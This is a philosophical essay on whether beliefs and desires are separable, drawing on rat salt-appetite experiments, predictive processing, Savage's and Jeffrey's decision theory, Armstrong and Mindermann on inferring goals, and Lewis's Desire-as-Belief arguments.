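Animal experiments avoid arguments about what moral words mean. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a metal lever would appear just before a solution as salty as the Dead Sea entered their mouths. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it, although the solution had disgusted them every time they had tasted it.

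A simple theory of learning predicts the opposite. Suppose a rat gives the lever a value *V* and updates it after each taste by this rule, where *r* is how good the taste was and *a* is how fast the rat learns:

new *V* = *V* + *a* × (*r* − *V*)

If *V* starts at 0, *a* is 0.5 and each taste is worth −10, *V* is −8.75 after three tastes. Depriving the rat of sodium doesn't change *V*, because *V* changes only when the rat tastes something. The rat should therefore avoid the lever until it has discovered that salt now tastes good.

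The rats behaved instead as if they combined what they had learned with the current state of their bodies. The psychologist Frederick Toates had proposed this kind of interaction in the 1980s, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. For example, a cue for food attracts a hungry animal much more than an animal that has just eaten. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reviews earlier experiments with similar results. Rats that had learned to connect a bitter or sour taste with salt drank the bitter or sour liquid when they first became short of sodium, even though it contained no salt.

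*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that losing sodium also changes how rats' brains respond to salt. Salt normally pushed the activity of certain dopamine neurons below its usual level. After the rats lost sodium, salt produced peaks in activity larger than those the researchers had seen when rats tasted sugar. But these rats were tasting the salt, so the recordings do not explain how a rat that has lost sodium could want salt before tasting it in that state.

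The lever experiment illustrates the Humean view well, because the rats' motivation reversed while what they had learned about the lever, that it comes before salt, stayed the same. But Nagel could accept this result, since he never denied that some desires, such as hunger, simply come over us. The experiment doesn't show that a belief can never produce a want, and rats may be the wrong animals for testing whether one can.

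It is also unclear how much the rats' "wanting" has in common with human desire. Gnawing the lever did not produce salt, so a rat with a desire for salt and a correct belief about how to get it would have had no reason to bite the lever. Berridge and his colleagues put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean this sort of attraction to a reward and its cues. A person who wants salt can plan to buy some, and the experiment does not show whether such plans depend on the same process.

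### Could a desire be a prediction?

The Humean description assumes that wanting and believing are different kinds of state. Some supporters of predictive processing, a group of theories about the brain, think they may be the same kind. On these theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce any mismatch. It can change the prediction, which is how we learn, or change the world, which is how we act. When a woman raises her arm, for instance, her brain first predicts the feeling of a raised arm. This doesn't match what she feels, and her muscles remove the mismatch by lifting the arm, which makes the prediction true.

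A goal would then be a prediction that the brain fulfils instead of revising. The rats could be described the same way. Their brains keep predicting a normal sodium level, their bodies signal a shortage, and eating salt would reduce the difference.

This theory has trouble explaining people who want what they don't expect. A shipwrecked sailor may be desperate for rescue and sure that nobody will come. If wanting rescue is predicting it, he predicts both that he will be rescued and that he won't. A supporter of the theory could reply that the two predictions belong to different levels of the brain or are given different weights. But one prediction would still respond to the evidence while the other persisted and drove him to light a signal fire, which is roughly how Smith distinguished belief from desire. Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press argued in 2020 that theories of this kind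 leave important features of thought and behaviour unexplained if they drop that distinction.

Even if goals are predictions, they might vary independently of everything else the brain predicts. Two sailors stranded on an island could have the same maps and the same opinion of their chances, while one stubbornly predicts that he will get home and the other that he will stay. They would agree about the currents and the wind, but one would build a raft and the other a hut. Storing goals and other predictions in the same form does not make one depend on the other.

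### Does moral learning depend on general learning?

According to Dung, Peter Railton (2020) hypothesized that learning moral values and learning to respond well to the rest of one's environment depend on each other. If this is true, someone who failed to develop one ability would tend to have trouble with the other. Railton was mainly interested in what this would mean for artificial systems, but he took some of his evidence from cognitive deficits in psychopaths.

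What children care about plausibly affects what they learn. Turiel thought that a child learns that hitting is wrong partly by seeing that it hurts. A child who minds when others are hurt has more reason than an indifferent child to notice what upsets them, and will probably learn a lot about people as a result.

Evidence from brain injuries in infancy supports part of the hypothesis. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex before they were sixteen months old. They behaved badly, like people injured as adults, but unlike Saver and Damasio's patient they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. Perhaps a person needs normal emotional reactions to acquire moral knowledge but can keep the knowledge after losing them. Two cases can only suggest this. They also support only half of what Railton needs, because both patients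 had normal basic cognitive abilities, so whatever stopped them from learning about morality had not stopped them from learning in general.

Aharoni and colleagues' finding about IQ has a similar limitation. If more intelligent offenders are better at telling moral from conventional wrongs, general ability may help people understand morality, but it doesn't follow that understanding morality helps them with anything else. Psychopaths are also an awkward example for Railton. Marshall and colleagues found so little wrong with their moral judgement that a failure to learn right from wrong can hardly explain any cognitive deficits they have.

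It is also unclear whether learning to respond to other people's suffering means learning to notice it or learning to be troubled by it. A good learner would notice suffering because it helps to predict what people will do, but a skilled bully also notices it without being troubled by it. Railton's hypothesis would connect intelligence with good goals only if general learning depended on being troubled by others' suffering, and there is much less evidence for that.

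### From human minds to other minds

One clear case is enough to show that one ability does not always depend on another. If Saver and Damasio described their patient correctly, an adult can reason well about what people ought to do and still fail to live by it. It is much harder to show that two abilities must go together. A stroke on the left side of the brain often weakens the right arm and makes it difficult to speak because the areas that control them are close together, but speech does not depend on the arm. Similarly, if everyone who stopped caring about others also stopped understanding morality, the cause might be the layout of the human brain or the way children happen to learn. Railton's hypothesis has the same limit. Dung points out that it is compatible with a superintelligence that has no morality, even if such a system would be unlikely to develop.

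The separations that researchers have found also fall far short of establishing the combinatorial claim that nearly any capability can go with nearly any final goal. Psychopathic offenders want money, freedom and company, as most people do, and a rat that needs salt wants something its ancestors also needed. None of these studies includes anyone who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. If no such person has ever lived, that may be because evolution did not favor such indifference, and we still would not know whether a mind with a different history could have it.

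## Does decision theory separate beliefs from desires?

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, assumes that beliefs and desires are separate. It describes an agent's credences, or degrees of belief, with a probability function and its desires with a utility function. Ramsey and Savage held that preferences alone reveal both functions. If they were right, the attributional claim, that behaviour fixes beliefs and desires separately, would be true at least of agents with consistent preferences.

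### Expected utility

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that it will occur. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, a woman is deciding whether to live on a boat. She assigns a utility of 10 to living on a sound boat, −20 to living on a storm-damaged one, and 2 to staying in her home town. If her credence that the boat is seaworthy is 0.8, moving has an expected utility of (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −20) = 4. This is higher than the utility of staying, so she should move.

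She should stay if her credence were only 0.7, or if she dreaded storm damage more, valuing it at −35, because either change would reduce moving's value to 1. Ramsey and Savage used an agent's other preferences to tell these two cases apart.

### How preferences reveal probabilities

Ramsey's method, set out in 1926, starts with something the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands. Suppose a man prefers a holiday to a book and can choose between two bets. One gives him the holiday if the coin lands heads and the book if it lands tails, and the other swaps the prizes. If he is indifferent between the bets, his credence in heads must be 1/2, since otherwise he would prefer the bet that gives him the holiday on the side he thinks likelier.

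We can then use the coin to measure his desires. If he is indifferent between a good dinner and a coin toss for the holiday or the book, the dinner's utility is halfway between theirs. If we set the book at 0 and the holiday at 1, the dinner is at 0.5, and we can find other points on the scale in the same way. These utilities let us measure his other beliefs. For example, he might be offered a gamble that gives him the holiday if it rains tomorrow and the book if it doesn't. If he values the gamble exactly as much as something with a utility of 0.7, his credence in rain is 0.7.

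Savage's 1954 version distinguishes states of the world, which the agent cannot control, from consequences, which the agent cares about. An act assigns a consequence to every state. If a woman would rather have £100 if it rains than £100 if her train is late, she presumably thinks rain more likely. We can narrow her credence in rain down to a number by comparing rain with finer and finer divisions of the possibilities, such as the outcomes of long runs of coin tosses.

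This works only if her bets are orderly. Savage required that the event she prefers to bet on should not depend on the size of the prize. He also required that if she prefers one consequence to another, she should prefer it whatever event she supposes has happened, leaving aside events that make no difference to her preferences. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, states the result that Savage proved from these and his other axioms. In a simplified form with finitely many states, it is that the agent prefers act *f* to act *g* exactly when

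*p*(*s*₁)*u*(*f*(*s*₁)) + *p*(*s*₂)*u*(*f*(*s*₂)) + … > *p*(*s*₁)*u*(*g*(*s*₁)) + *p*(*s*₂)*u*(*g*(*s*₂)) + …

Only one probability function *p* will do, and the utility function *u* is fixed except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. Results of this kind are called representation theorems. According to Elliott's *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, philosophers have used them both to define credences in terms of preferences and to argue that credences ought to obey the laws of probability.

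A representation theorem proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. It does not prove that the agent has two mental states corresponding to the probabilities *p* and utilities *u*, or that these states cause its choices. *Realism and representations in decision theory* gives five ways of transforming *p* that can yield the same preferences if we also change the rule for combining beliefs with utilities. For example, we could replace each credence *p* with *b* = 9*p* + 1, so that certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1. If the agent then adds up *bu* − *u* instead of *pu*, every total is nine times as large and the ranking of acts stays the same.

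This example is not very troubling, because *b* looks like the same attitude on a different scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that even if the theorem can be read in other ways, the best explanation of the agent's preferences seems to be that it has the beliefs and desires in the usual representation. It would be more worrying if the same preferences fitted two descriptions that differed on which of two events the agent thought more likely.

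The theorems also need far more preferences than anyone could display in choices. Savage's agent ranks every possible act, including ones nobody will ever offer it. *Decision Theory* reports that most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgement that explains choices, not as the choices themselves. So even if Savage succeeded completely, he would show only that preferences determine beliefs and desires, not that behaviour determines preferences.

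### The man whose wife is ill

The more serious problem is that the value of a prize can depend on what has happened. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987) raises this problem with the case of a man whose wife is gravely ill. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on whether she will survive.

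Suppose he thinks she is as likely to live as to die. If she lives, he will value money in proportion to its amount, but if she dies, he will become so cautious that £*x* is worth only √*x* to him. He can bet that she will die, or that she will live *and* a spinner with five equal sections will land on red, which he gives a probability of 0.1. For a prize of £100, the spinner bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he prefers the spinner bet. For a prize of £9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he prefers the bet on her death. His choices make it seem that he changes his mind about which event is more likely when the prize changes, although his beliefs stay the same.

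Savage's axioms at least expose this problem, because Mr Smith's preference between the bets depends on the size of the prize. They would also expose it if grief made him an ascetic who found money a burden, because he would then rather bet on an impossible event than on his wife's death.

Baccelli's other two cases satisfy every axiom. Suppose that Mr Smith thinks his wife is as likely to live as to die, and that each pound would be worth half as much to him if she died. He is then indifferent between £10 if she lives and £20 if she dies. Savage's method assumes that a pound is worth the same to him either way, so it yields a credence of 2/3 that she will live, instead of 1/2. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, the method yields a credence of 0 that she will die, however likely he thinks it is.

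In general, we can multiply the probability of each state by a positive number, divide the utilities of all consequences in that state by the same number, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The ranking of acts stays the same because every product of probability and utility changes in the same proportion. Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only if we assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state. His axioms ensure that we can represent the agent's preferences with such utilities, but no preference between acts shows that the agent's utilities are in fact the same in every state.

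Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990 using currencies. In a simplified version of their case, a trader thinks that a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow. She is indifferent between receiving a dollar if it is worth 100 yen and receiving a dollar if it is worth 200, so if dollars have a constant value for her, her credence in each rate is 1/2. But she must also be indifferent between receiving 100 yen at the first rate and 200 yen at the second, since each is worth a dollar. If yen have a constant value for her, her credence in the first rate is 2/3. We may know from other evidence that she shops in dollars, but we can't tell from her bets alone which currency has a constant value for her, or therefore which credence she has.

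Ramsey's method has a similar weakness. If the holiday is at the beach, it is worth less in the rain, and the man will bet as if he thought rain less likely than he actually does. A follower of Ramsey could insist that the prizes be complete descriptions of how things turn out, including the weather. Then no prize is available in two different states, and Baccelli thinks this framework cannot express the problem and so does not solve it.

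Savage answered Aumann in much the same way, by redescribing the consequences. Mr Smith wins either £50 with his wife alive or £50 with his wife dead. This is natural, but Savage's theory needs acts that yield the same consequence in every state, including one that gives Mr Smith £50 and a living wife even if the operation kills her. It is hard to see how anyone could choose such an act, or what we could learn from being told that he would.

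Edi Karni and David Schmeidler's solution is to ask Mr Smith about imaginary lotteries in which the probabilities are given. For example, he might be asked to suppose that his wife has an even chance of living, and to compare £10 if she lives with £20 if she dies. His answer doesn't depend on his own opinion of her chances, so if he is indifferent, money would be worth half as much to him after her death. If he is also indifferent between these prizes in his ordinary bets, his own credence that she will live must be 1/2. This method works for most of the husbands Baccelli describes. We learn less from it about the man for whom money would mean nothing if his wife died, though it can show that he refuses to bet on her death because of grief and not because he is confident she will live.

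The method relies on what Mr Smith says he would prefer if he had different beliefs. For some of the lotteries, he has to compare prospects across conflicting sets of beliefs, which is a choice nobody ever faces. Baccelli therefore concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. Some decision theorists have given up on separating probability from utility and work only with their products, which are enough to predict much behaviour. But Mrs Smith wants to know her husband's opinion rather than how he will bet, and she can't work it out from those products.

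### Jeffrey's theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the distinction between states and consequences. In his theory, an agent has both a credence in a proposition and a desirability for it, which measures how much the agent wants it to be true. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the theory using one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. How much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely it is to drown her. Ethan Bolker's axioms for the theory assume that propositions can be divided like this forever.

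If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose a swim without cramp has a desirability of 10 and a swim with cramp has a desirability of −20. If the swimmer thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of getting cramp, the desirability of swimming is 7. If she learns that the chance is 30 per cent, it falls to 1, though she likes swimming and dislikes cramp as much as before. Jeffrey's theory therefore uses separate functions for beliefs and desires, but makes an agent's desire for almost anything depend on its beliefs.

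The theory also avoids some far-fetched gambles. Savage's agent may have to imagine that a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather, whereas Jeffrey's agent keeps its actual beliefs about what causes what. The cost is that its preferences no longer determine its credences. If we set the desirability of a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", to 0, we can replace P and V with

P′ = P(*c*V + 1) and V′ = V / (*c*V + 1)

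for any number *c* that keeps *c*V + 1 positive. The new probabilities still add up to 1, because the average of V over all possibilities is the desirability of the tautology, which is 0. P′ × V′ always equals P × V, so the averaging formula still holds. And V′ rises whenever V does, so every preference stays the same.

A farmer thinks that a good, an average and a bad harvest are equally likely, and gives them desirabilities of 3, 0 and −3. With *c* = 1/6, the three values of *c*V + 1 are 3/2, 1 and 1/2. The table lists every piece of news she might hear about the harvest, from most to least welcome.

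| News | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Good or average | 2/3 | 1.5 | 5/6 | 1.2 |
| Average | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Good or bad | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Good, average or bad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average or bad | 2/3 | −1.5 | 1/2 | −2 |
| Bad | 1/3 | −3 | 1/6 | −6 |

Both descriptions put the news in the same order, with the same three ties at 0. But on the original description, she thinks a good harvest and a bad one equally likely, and would mind a bad one as much as she would enjoy a good one. On the new description, she thinks a good harvest three times as likely as a bad one, but a bad one would be three times as bad as a good one would be good. The descriptions differ on whether she thinks a good harvest more likely than a bad one, so this is not just a change of units like the one from *p* to 9*p* + 1.

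We can still infer something about her credences from her preferences. Broome describes a test for two incompatible propositions that she wants equally. We combine each with a third that she wants more or less than them, and if she is indifferent between the two combinations, the two original propositions are equally probable. The test cannot compare a good harvest with a bad one because she doesn't want them equally. It does not settle *c* either, because propositions with the same desirability have the same value of *c*V + 1, so their probabilities keep the same ratio. For instance, "good or bad" is twice as probable as "average" on both descriptions.

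The size of *c* is limited too. In the farmer's case it must lie between −1/3 and 1/3, or some probability would be zero or negative. If there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for her, *c* would have to be 0 and her credences would be unique. But it would be odd if we could know what someone believed about the harvest only because her desires had no limit.

### What could break the tie?

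The simplest way to get further evidence is to ask the farmer which harvest she thinks more likely. According to Steele and Stefánsson's (2020) *Notes to Decision Theory*, if propositions can always be divided further, as Bolker assumes, then two probability functions that put all propositions in the same order of likelihood must be identical. A full set of her comparisons would therefore settle her credences. She may also be able to tell by introspection, which Steele and Stefánsson mention as evidence that an agent has about itself and other people lack.

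Bradley (1997), in *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory*, sought a solution closer to choice. He treated the multiplicity in Jeffrey's theory as a formal version of the general problem that people's actions do not determine what they believe and want. To solve it, he added preferences about conditionals, such as "if the harvest is bad, the insurance will pay". He proved that a rational ranking of enough conditionals determines a single probability function, and determines desirabilities apart from their scale. The proof assumes that the probability of "if A, then B" is the probability of B given A. Because no ordinary proposition can always have that probability, Bradley had to let what a conditional expresses vary with its context. Someone who rejects this account of conditionals can reject his solution.

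We might also rule out a description because it gives the agent strange beliefs. *Probability is real and value is complex*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a traveller at a fork who may be in either of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to take either path, whichever world she is in. With *c* = −1/2, the formula still makes going left the better choice, but her credence that she is in Right World if she goes left rises from 1/2 to 5/7, so she would have to treat her own choice of path as evidence about which world she is in.

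If we assume that the traveller's choice gives her no evidence about which world she is in, then *c* must be 0, which picks out one description. This is reasonable to assume of a sensible traveller, but it is an assumption about her beliefs, and her preferences fit the odder description just as well.

We may not be able to tell which description is right by watching the farmer learn. If she hears that the harvest was not average and updates her credences in the standard way, both descriptions predict the same new preferences, since each keeps the remaining possibilities in the same order as before. Knowing her evidence would help. If her records show equal numbers of good and bad harvests, we have reason to prefer the description on which she thinks them equally likely, assuming she forms her beliefs reasonably.

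### Agents who make mistakes

All these theorems are about agents with consistent preferences. Real people forget things, give in to temptation and miscalculate, so an observer has to work out how they reason as well as what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem for computer systems that try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. The paper represents a person's goals by a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* is whatever turns a reward function into a *policy*, an account of what the person would do in every situation.

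Take a novice who loses most of his games of chess. We would naturally say that he wants to win and plans badly. But his policy also fits at least four other descriptions:

- He wants nothing, and his planner produces the same moves whatever the reward.
- He wants to make exactly the moves he makes, and he plans perfectly.
- He wants to avoid exactly the moves he makes, and his planner always picks what he wants least.
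- He wants to lose, and his planner has all the faults of the natural description in reverse.

Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. The ambiguity also matters in practice, because a system built to help the novice should teach him better openings if he wants to win and worse ones if he wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that whatever such a system does, there is some reward function on which it falls at least half as far short as the worst possible system could.

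Choosing the simplest description that fits the policy does little to narrow the choice. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Running a fitting planner on its reward reproduces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The first three descriptions in the list add only a few instructions to the policy, which makes them about as simple as possible. The last one adds little more than two minus signs to the natural description, so simplicity hardly helps us tell whether the agent wants to win or to lose.

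The natural description is probably longer than the first three because it has to separate the person's errors from his aims. For example, experiments have shown that thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a shopper would have to state how much her tastes and the irrelevant number each affect what she pays for each item. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Their result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, because the natural description could be the shortest in a contrived one.

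They call the problem an instance of the is-ought gap, but it fits only loosely. Whether the novice wants to win is a question of fact about him, not about what he ought to do. Calling one of his moves a mistake may still be a value judgement, if it means he ought to have reasoned differently.

People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable planning, and that these do not come from observing behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient to work out what a person wants. One approach researchers have already tried starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. Others build in particular weaknesses, such as impatience.

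Another reply is that we can know more about the novice than his policy. He may tell us that he wants to win, but the policy already includes everything he would say, and someone who chooses moves that work against his goals might also say the opposite of what he wants. Evidence about his brain is more promising, because a policy records only which move he makes, not how he chose it. If we found that he compares several moves and rejects those that would lose his queen, it would be hard to believe that he wants nothing. We would still have to decide whether a signal in his brain marks a move as attractive or repellent. If the same signal appears when he eats something he enjoys, we can reasonably take it to mark attraction, as long as we assume that people generally want what they enjoy.

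Beliefs and desires could still be distinct despite this ambiguity. The farmer may have definite expectations about the harvest that her preferences don't reveal, just as a rectangle has a length and width that its area doesn't reveal. Savage's theory uses separate functions for credences and utilities, and it allows every combination of the two because he added no further restriction. It therefore assumes, but does not prove, that any goal can go with any beliefs. Someone who thinks a rational agent must want whatever it believes to be good could accept the theory and add that restriction, although Lewis used Jeffrey's version of the theory to argue that the restriction leads to problems.

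## Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

Someone can seem to act on a belief about what is good, against everything they want. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) gives an example in which your philosophy department has to choose between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that, all things considered, it would be good if Meane got the job.

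Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. You look forward to having Neiss as a colleague. Your desire to hire the best candidate gives you no such pleasure, but it is still a desire. This reply resembles Hume's appeal to calm passions. The anti-Humean can answer that the cold desire may just be the belief that it would be good to hire Meane. Lewis tried to show that decision theory rules this out.

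### Lewis's proof

The Desire-as-Belief thesis says that for every proposition A there is another proposition A*, which we can read as "A is good", such that the desirability of A for a rational agent always equals the agent's credence in A*:

V(A) = C(A*)

Credences run from 0 to 1, so the thesis needs a scale of desirability with the same range. The thesis is about rational agents because ordinary people, like Smith's depressed woman, often fail to want what they think is good.

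Lewis's sequel, *Desire as belief II*, first published in 1996, contains his simplest refutation. As Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The equation must still hold after an agent learns that A is true. Its new desirability for A must then equal its new credence in A*, which is C(A* given A).
2. Learning that A is true does not change how much the agent wants A to be true.
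3. So V(A) equals C(A* given A) as well as C(A*).
4. So C(A*) = C(A* given A). In other words, A and A* must be probabilistically independent for every rational agent.

But an agent that satisfies the last line can easily stop satisfying it. Suppose a member of the department missed the meeting and is waiting for the result. Let A be "Meane got the job" and A* be "it would be good if Meane got the job". A colleague tells her, "If they turned Meane down, they made a mistake." Suppose all she learns from this rules out just one possibility, that Meane didn't get the job and it would not have been good if Meane had. If she updates by conditionalization, she drops that possibility and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion.

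| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A and A* | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| A and not A* | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Not A and A* | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 |

Before the remark, her credence in A* is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Her credence in A* given A is also 0.6, since 0.3 is 60 per cent of 0.5. So V(A) is 0.6 and the thesis holds. After the remark, her credence in A* is 0.75. But the remark was only about what is true if Meane did not get the job, so her credence in A* given A is still 0.6, and so is V(A). The thesis requires V(A) to equal her credence in A*, so it no longer holds.

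The gap can be much larger. If she had started with a credence of 0.1 in each of A and A*, and treated them as independent, the same remark would have raised her credence in A* to about 0.53 and left V(A) at 0.1. So weaker versions of the thesis, on which desire is only close to belief or proportional to it, also fail.

Lewis's original 1988 proof was harder but reached the same conclusion, using evidence that changes the probability of something without making it certain. As the strength of such evidence varies, credence in A* changes as a linear function of it, while V(A) changes as a ratio of two linear functions, so the two do not stay equal except in trivial cases.

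Both proofs assume that rational agents update by a standard rule such as conditionalization, and that A* is the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. They also assume what later writers call Invariance, that an agent's desire for A does not depend on whether the agent believes A is true. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, points out that they further assume any proposition could be the whole of what someone learns. The colleague's remark would normally tell the woman something about Meane's merits too. But to save the thesis this way, a defender would have to show that no rational agent could ever learn only that "neither" is false, and it is hard to see why that would be impossible.

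### Desire as expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replied that neither side needs the Desire-as-Belief thesis. He proposed that a rational person desires something to a degree equal to its expected goodness. Let G₁ say that the world as a whole is good to degree *g*₁, G₂ that it is good to degree *g*₂, and so on. Then

V(A) = *g*₁ × C(G₁ given A) + *g*₂ × C(G₂ given A) + …

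Suppose the world will be good to degree 1 if the department has made the right choice and to degree 0 if it hasn't. For the woman waiting for news, Meane's getting the job is worth (1 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.4) = 0.6. It is worth the same after her colleague's remark, because 0.6 and 0.4 were already her credences on the supposition that Meane got the job.

Broome's thesis also corrects a simpler fault in Lewis's target, the Desire-as-Belief thesis, which confuses how sure we are that something is good with how good it is. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat and may drown. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, but you think saving both friends would be about twice as desirable as saving one. If saving both is worth 1 and saving neither is worth 0, saving Ann alone is worth 0.5. The Desire-as-Belief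 thesis then allows you to be at most 50% sure that saving her would be good. With six friends in the water, the limit would be one in six. The example involves no learning, so it counts against the thesis even if Lewis's assumptions about learning are wrong. On Broome's view, you can be certain that saving Ann would be good to degree 0.5.

Broome's equation is a consistent way to state the anti-Humean view, but it gives no reason to believe that view. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the equation follows from Jeffrey's theory as soon as we sort possible worlds by how good they are. Broome thought that Humeans and anti-Humeans could both accept it, and would disagree only about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. Williams adds that it connects desire only with judgements about complete outcomes. An anti-Humean may also want to explain how believing it would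 be good to give this money to charity can move someone to give it.

### Causal decision theory and idealised agents

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggested that the anti-Humean could adopt causal decision theory instead. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of A depends on how good things probably are if A is true, whereas in causal decision theory it depends on how good they would be if A were true. Williams illustrates the difference with Kennedy's assassination. If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald *had not* shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived.

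Invariance fails in causal decision theory, as Newcomb's problem shows. A woman can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box that holds £1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put £1 million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, or left it empty if he expected her to take both. Suppose she thinks the closed box is as likely to hold the million as to be empty. Her choice cannot change what is in the box, so the causal value of taking both is £501,000. If she then learns that she will take both, she becomes almost sure that the closed box is empty, and the value falls to little more than £1,000. Step 2 of Lewis's proof is therefore false on this theory.

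Williams shows that this is only a partial escape. If an agent is certain how every outcome depends on what it does, then in the best-known versions of causal decision theory, supposing that it *had* done something gives the same probabilities as supposing that it did, so Lewis's proof applies again. One version escapes the proof, but Williams thinks following it would lead to terrible choices. Suppose you can have one sweet, or play a game that gives you two sweets unless a long series of coin tosses all land heads, in which case you go to hell. On some theories of conditionals, it is true that the coins would not all land heads if you played. On this version of causal decision theory, the risk of hell would then carry no weight, and you should play. Ann and Bob are also as much of a problem for a causal version of the thesis as for the original.

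Byrne and Hájek also suggested that Lewis's refutation may apply only to hyper-idealised agents, since real people don't have exact credences or update them perfectly. But imprecise credences would not explain a difference as large as the one between 0.53 and 0.1, and an anti-Humean who gives up on ideal agents has to make the view fit real people, who often don't want what they think is good. They also allow the anti-Humean to deny that decision theory can express the view at all. That would avoid the proof, but the anti-Humean would then need some other account of how strong a desire a belief should produce.

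### Does "good" mean the same for every agent?

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but note that it assumes a fixed A*. They suggest that the content of "A is good" may depend on the thinker's state of mind, much as the content of "I am hungry" depends on who says it. When the woman hears her colleague's remark, "it would be good if Meane got the job" may then express a different proposition, in which her credence is still 0.6.

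Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. If any proposition will do as long as it has the right probability, we could use "this ten-sided die will land on six or lower". Hájek and Pettit answer that several theories of ethics give a principled reason for the content to change. On one such theory, which Moore described, to call something good is to say that one approves of it.

A familiar objection is that people could then never disagree about what is good. If Mary calls the appointment good and John says it isn't, each is only reporting an attitude, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can treat such a difference as a sign that someone has formed an attitude badly. They think this is especially plausible if the right action is the one with the most expected goodness according to the agent's own credences. Two people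 who agree about what is valuable but not about which action is right would then have different credences and could learn from each other's evidence.

This reply is a fair answer to the problem of disagreement, but it has other weaknesses. Someone may be certain that she approves of a cup of tea but want it only mildly, so that her credence that she approves is close to 1 and her desire is far lower. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), an earlier draft of Bradley and Stefánsson's paper, makes a similar point, that the proposal has no degrees of goodness and so cannot handle the case of Ann and Bob. It is also hard to see why a Humean would object to a belief that one approves of something. Such a belief seems to report a desire, whereas the anti-Humean wanted a belief that could produce or replace a desire.

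### Does wanting something depend on whether it is true?

Stefánsson writes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that several notable philosophers have accepted Invariance, but Bradley and Stefánsson argue that it contradicts the theory Lewis was using. Jeffrey measured desirability by how welcome news would be, and gave a tautology the value 0 because it is never news. Suppose a patient is waiting for a test result, and a clear result would always be 20 units better for her than a bad one. If she thinks the two are equally likely, a clear result has a desirability of 10 and a bad one −10. If her credence in a clear result is 0.9, the values are 2 and −18. Once she knows that the result is clear, its desirability is 0. This drop to 0 fits Socrates' remark in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they don't have, and it fits how economists measure a desire, by what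 someone would give up to satisfy it.

Lewis could answer that he uses a different scale. The patient still thinks a clear result is much better than a bad one, and the difference stays at 20 units. If we measure from a fixed worst outcome to a fixed best one, rather than from what she currently expects, learning the result doesn't change the value of either. Bradley and Stefánsson themselves say that the Desire-as-Belief thesis requires a scale on which what is certainly bad is 0 and what is certainly good is 1.

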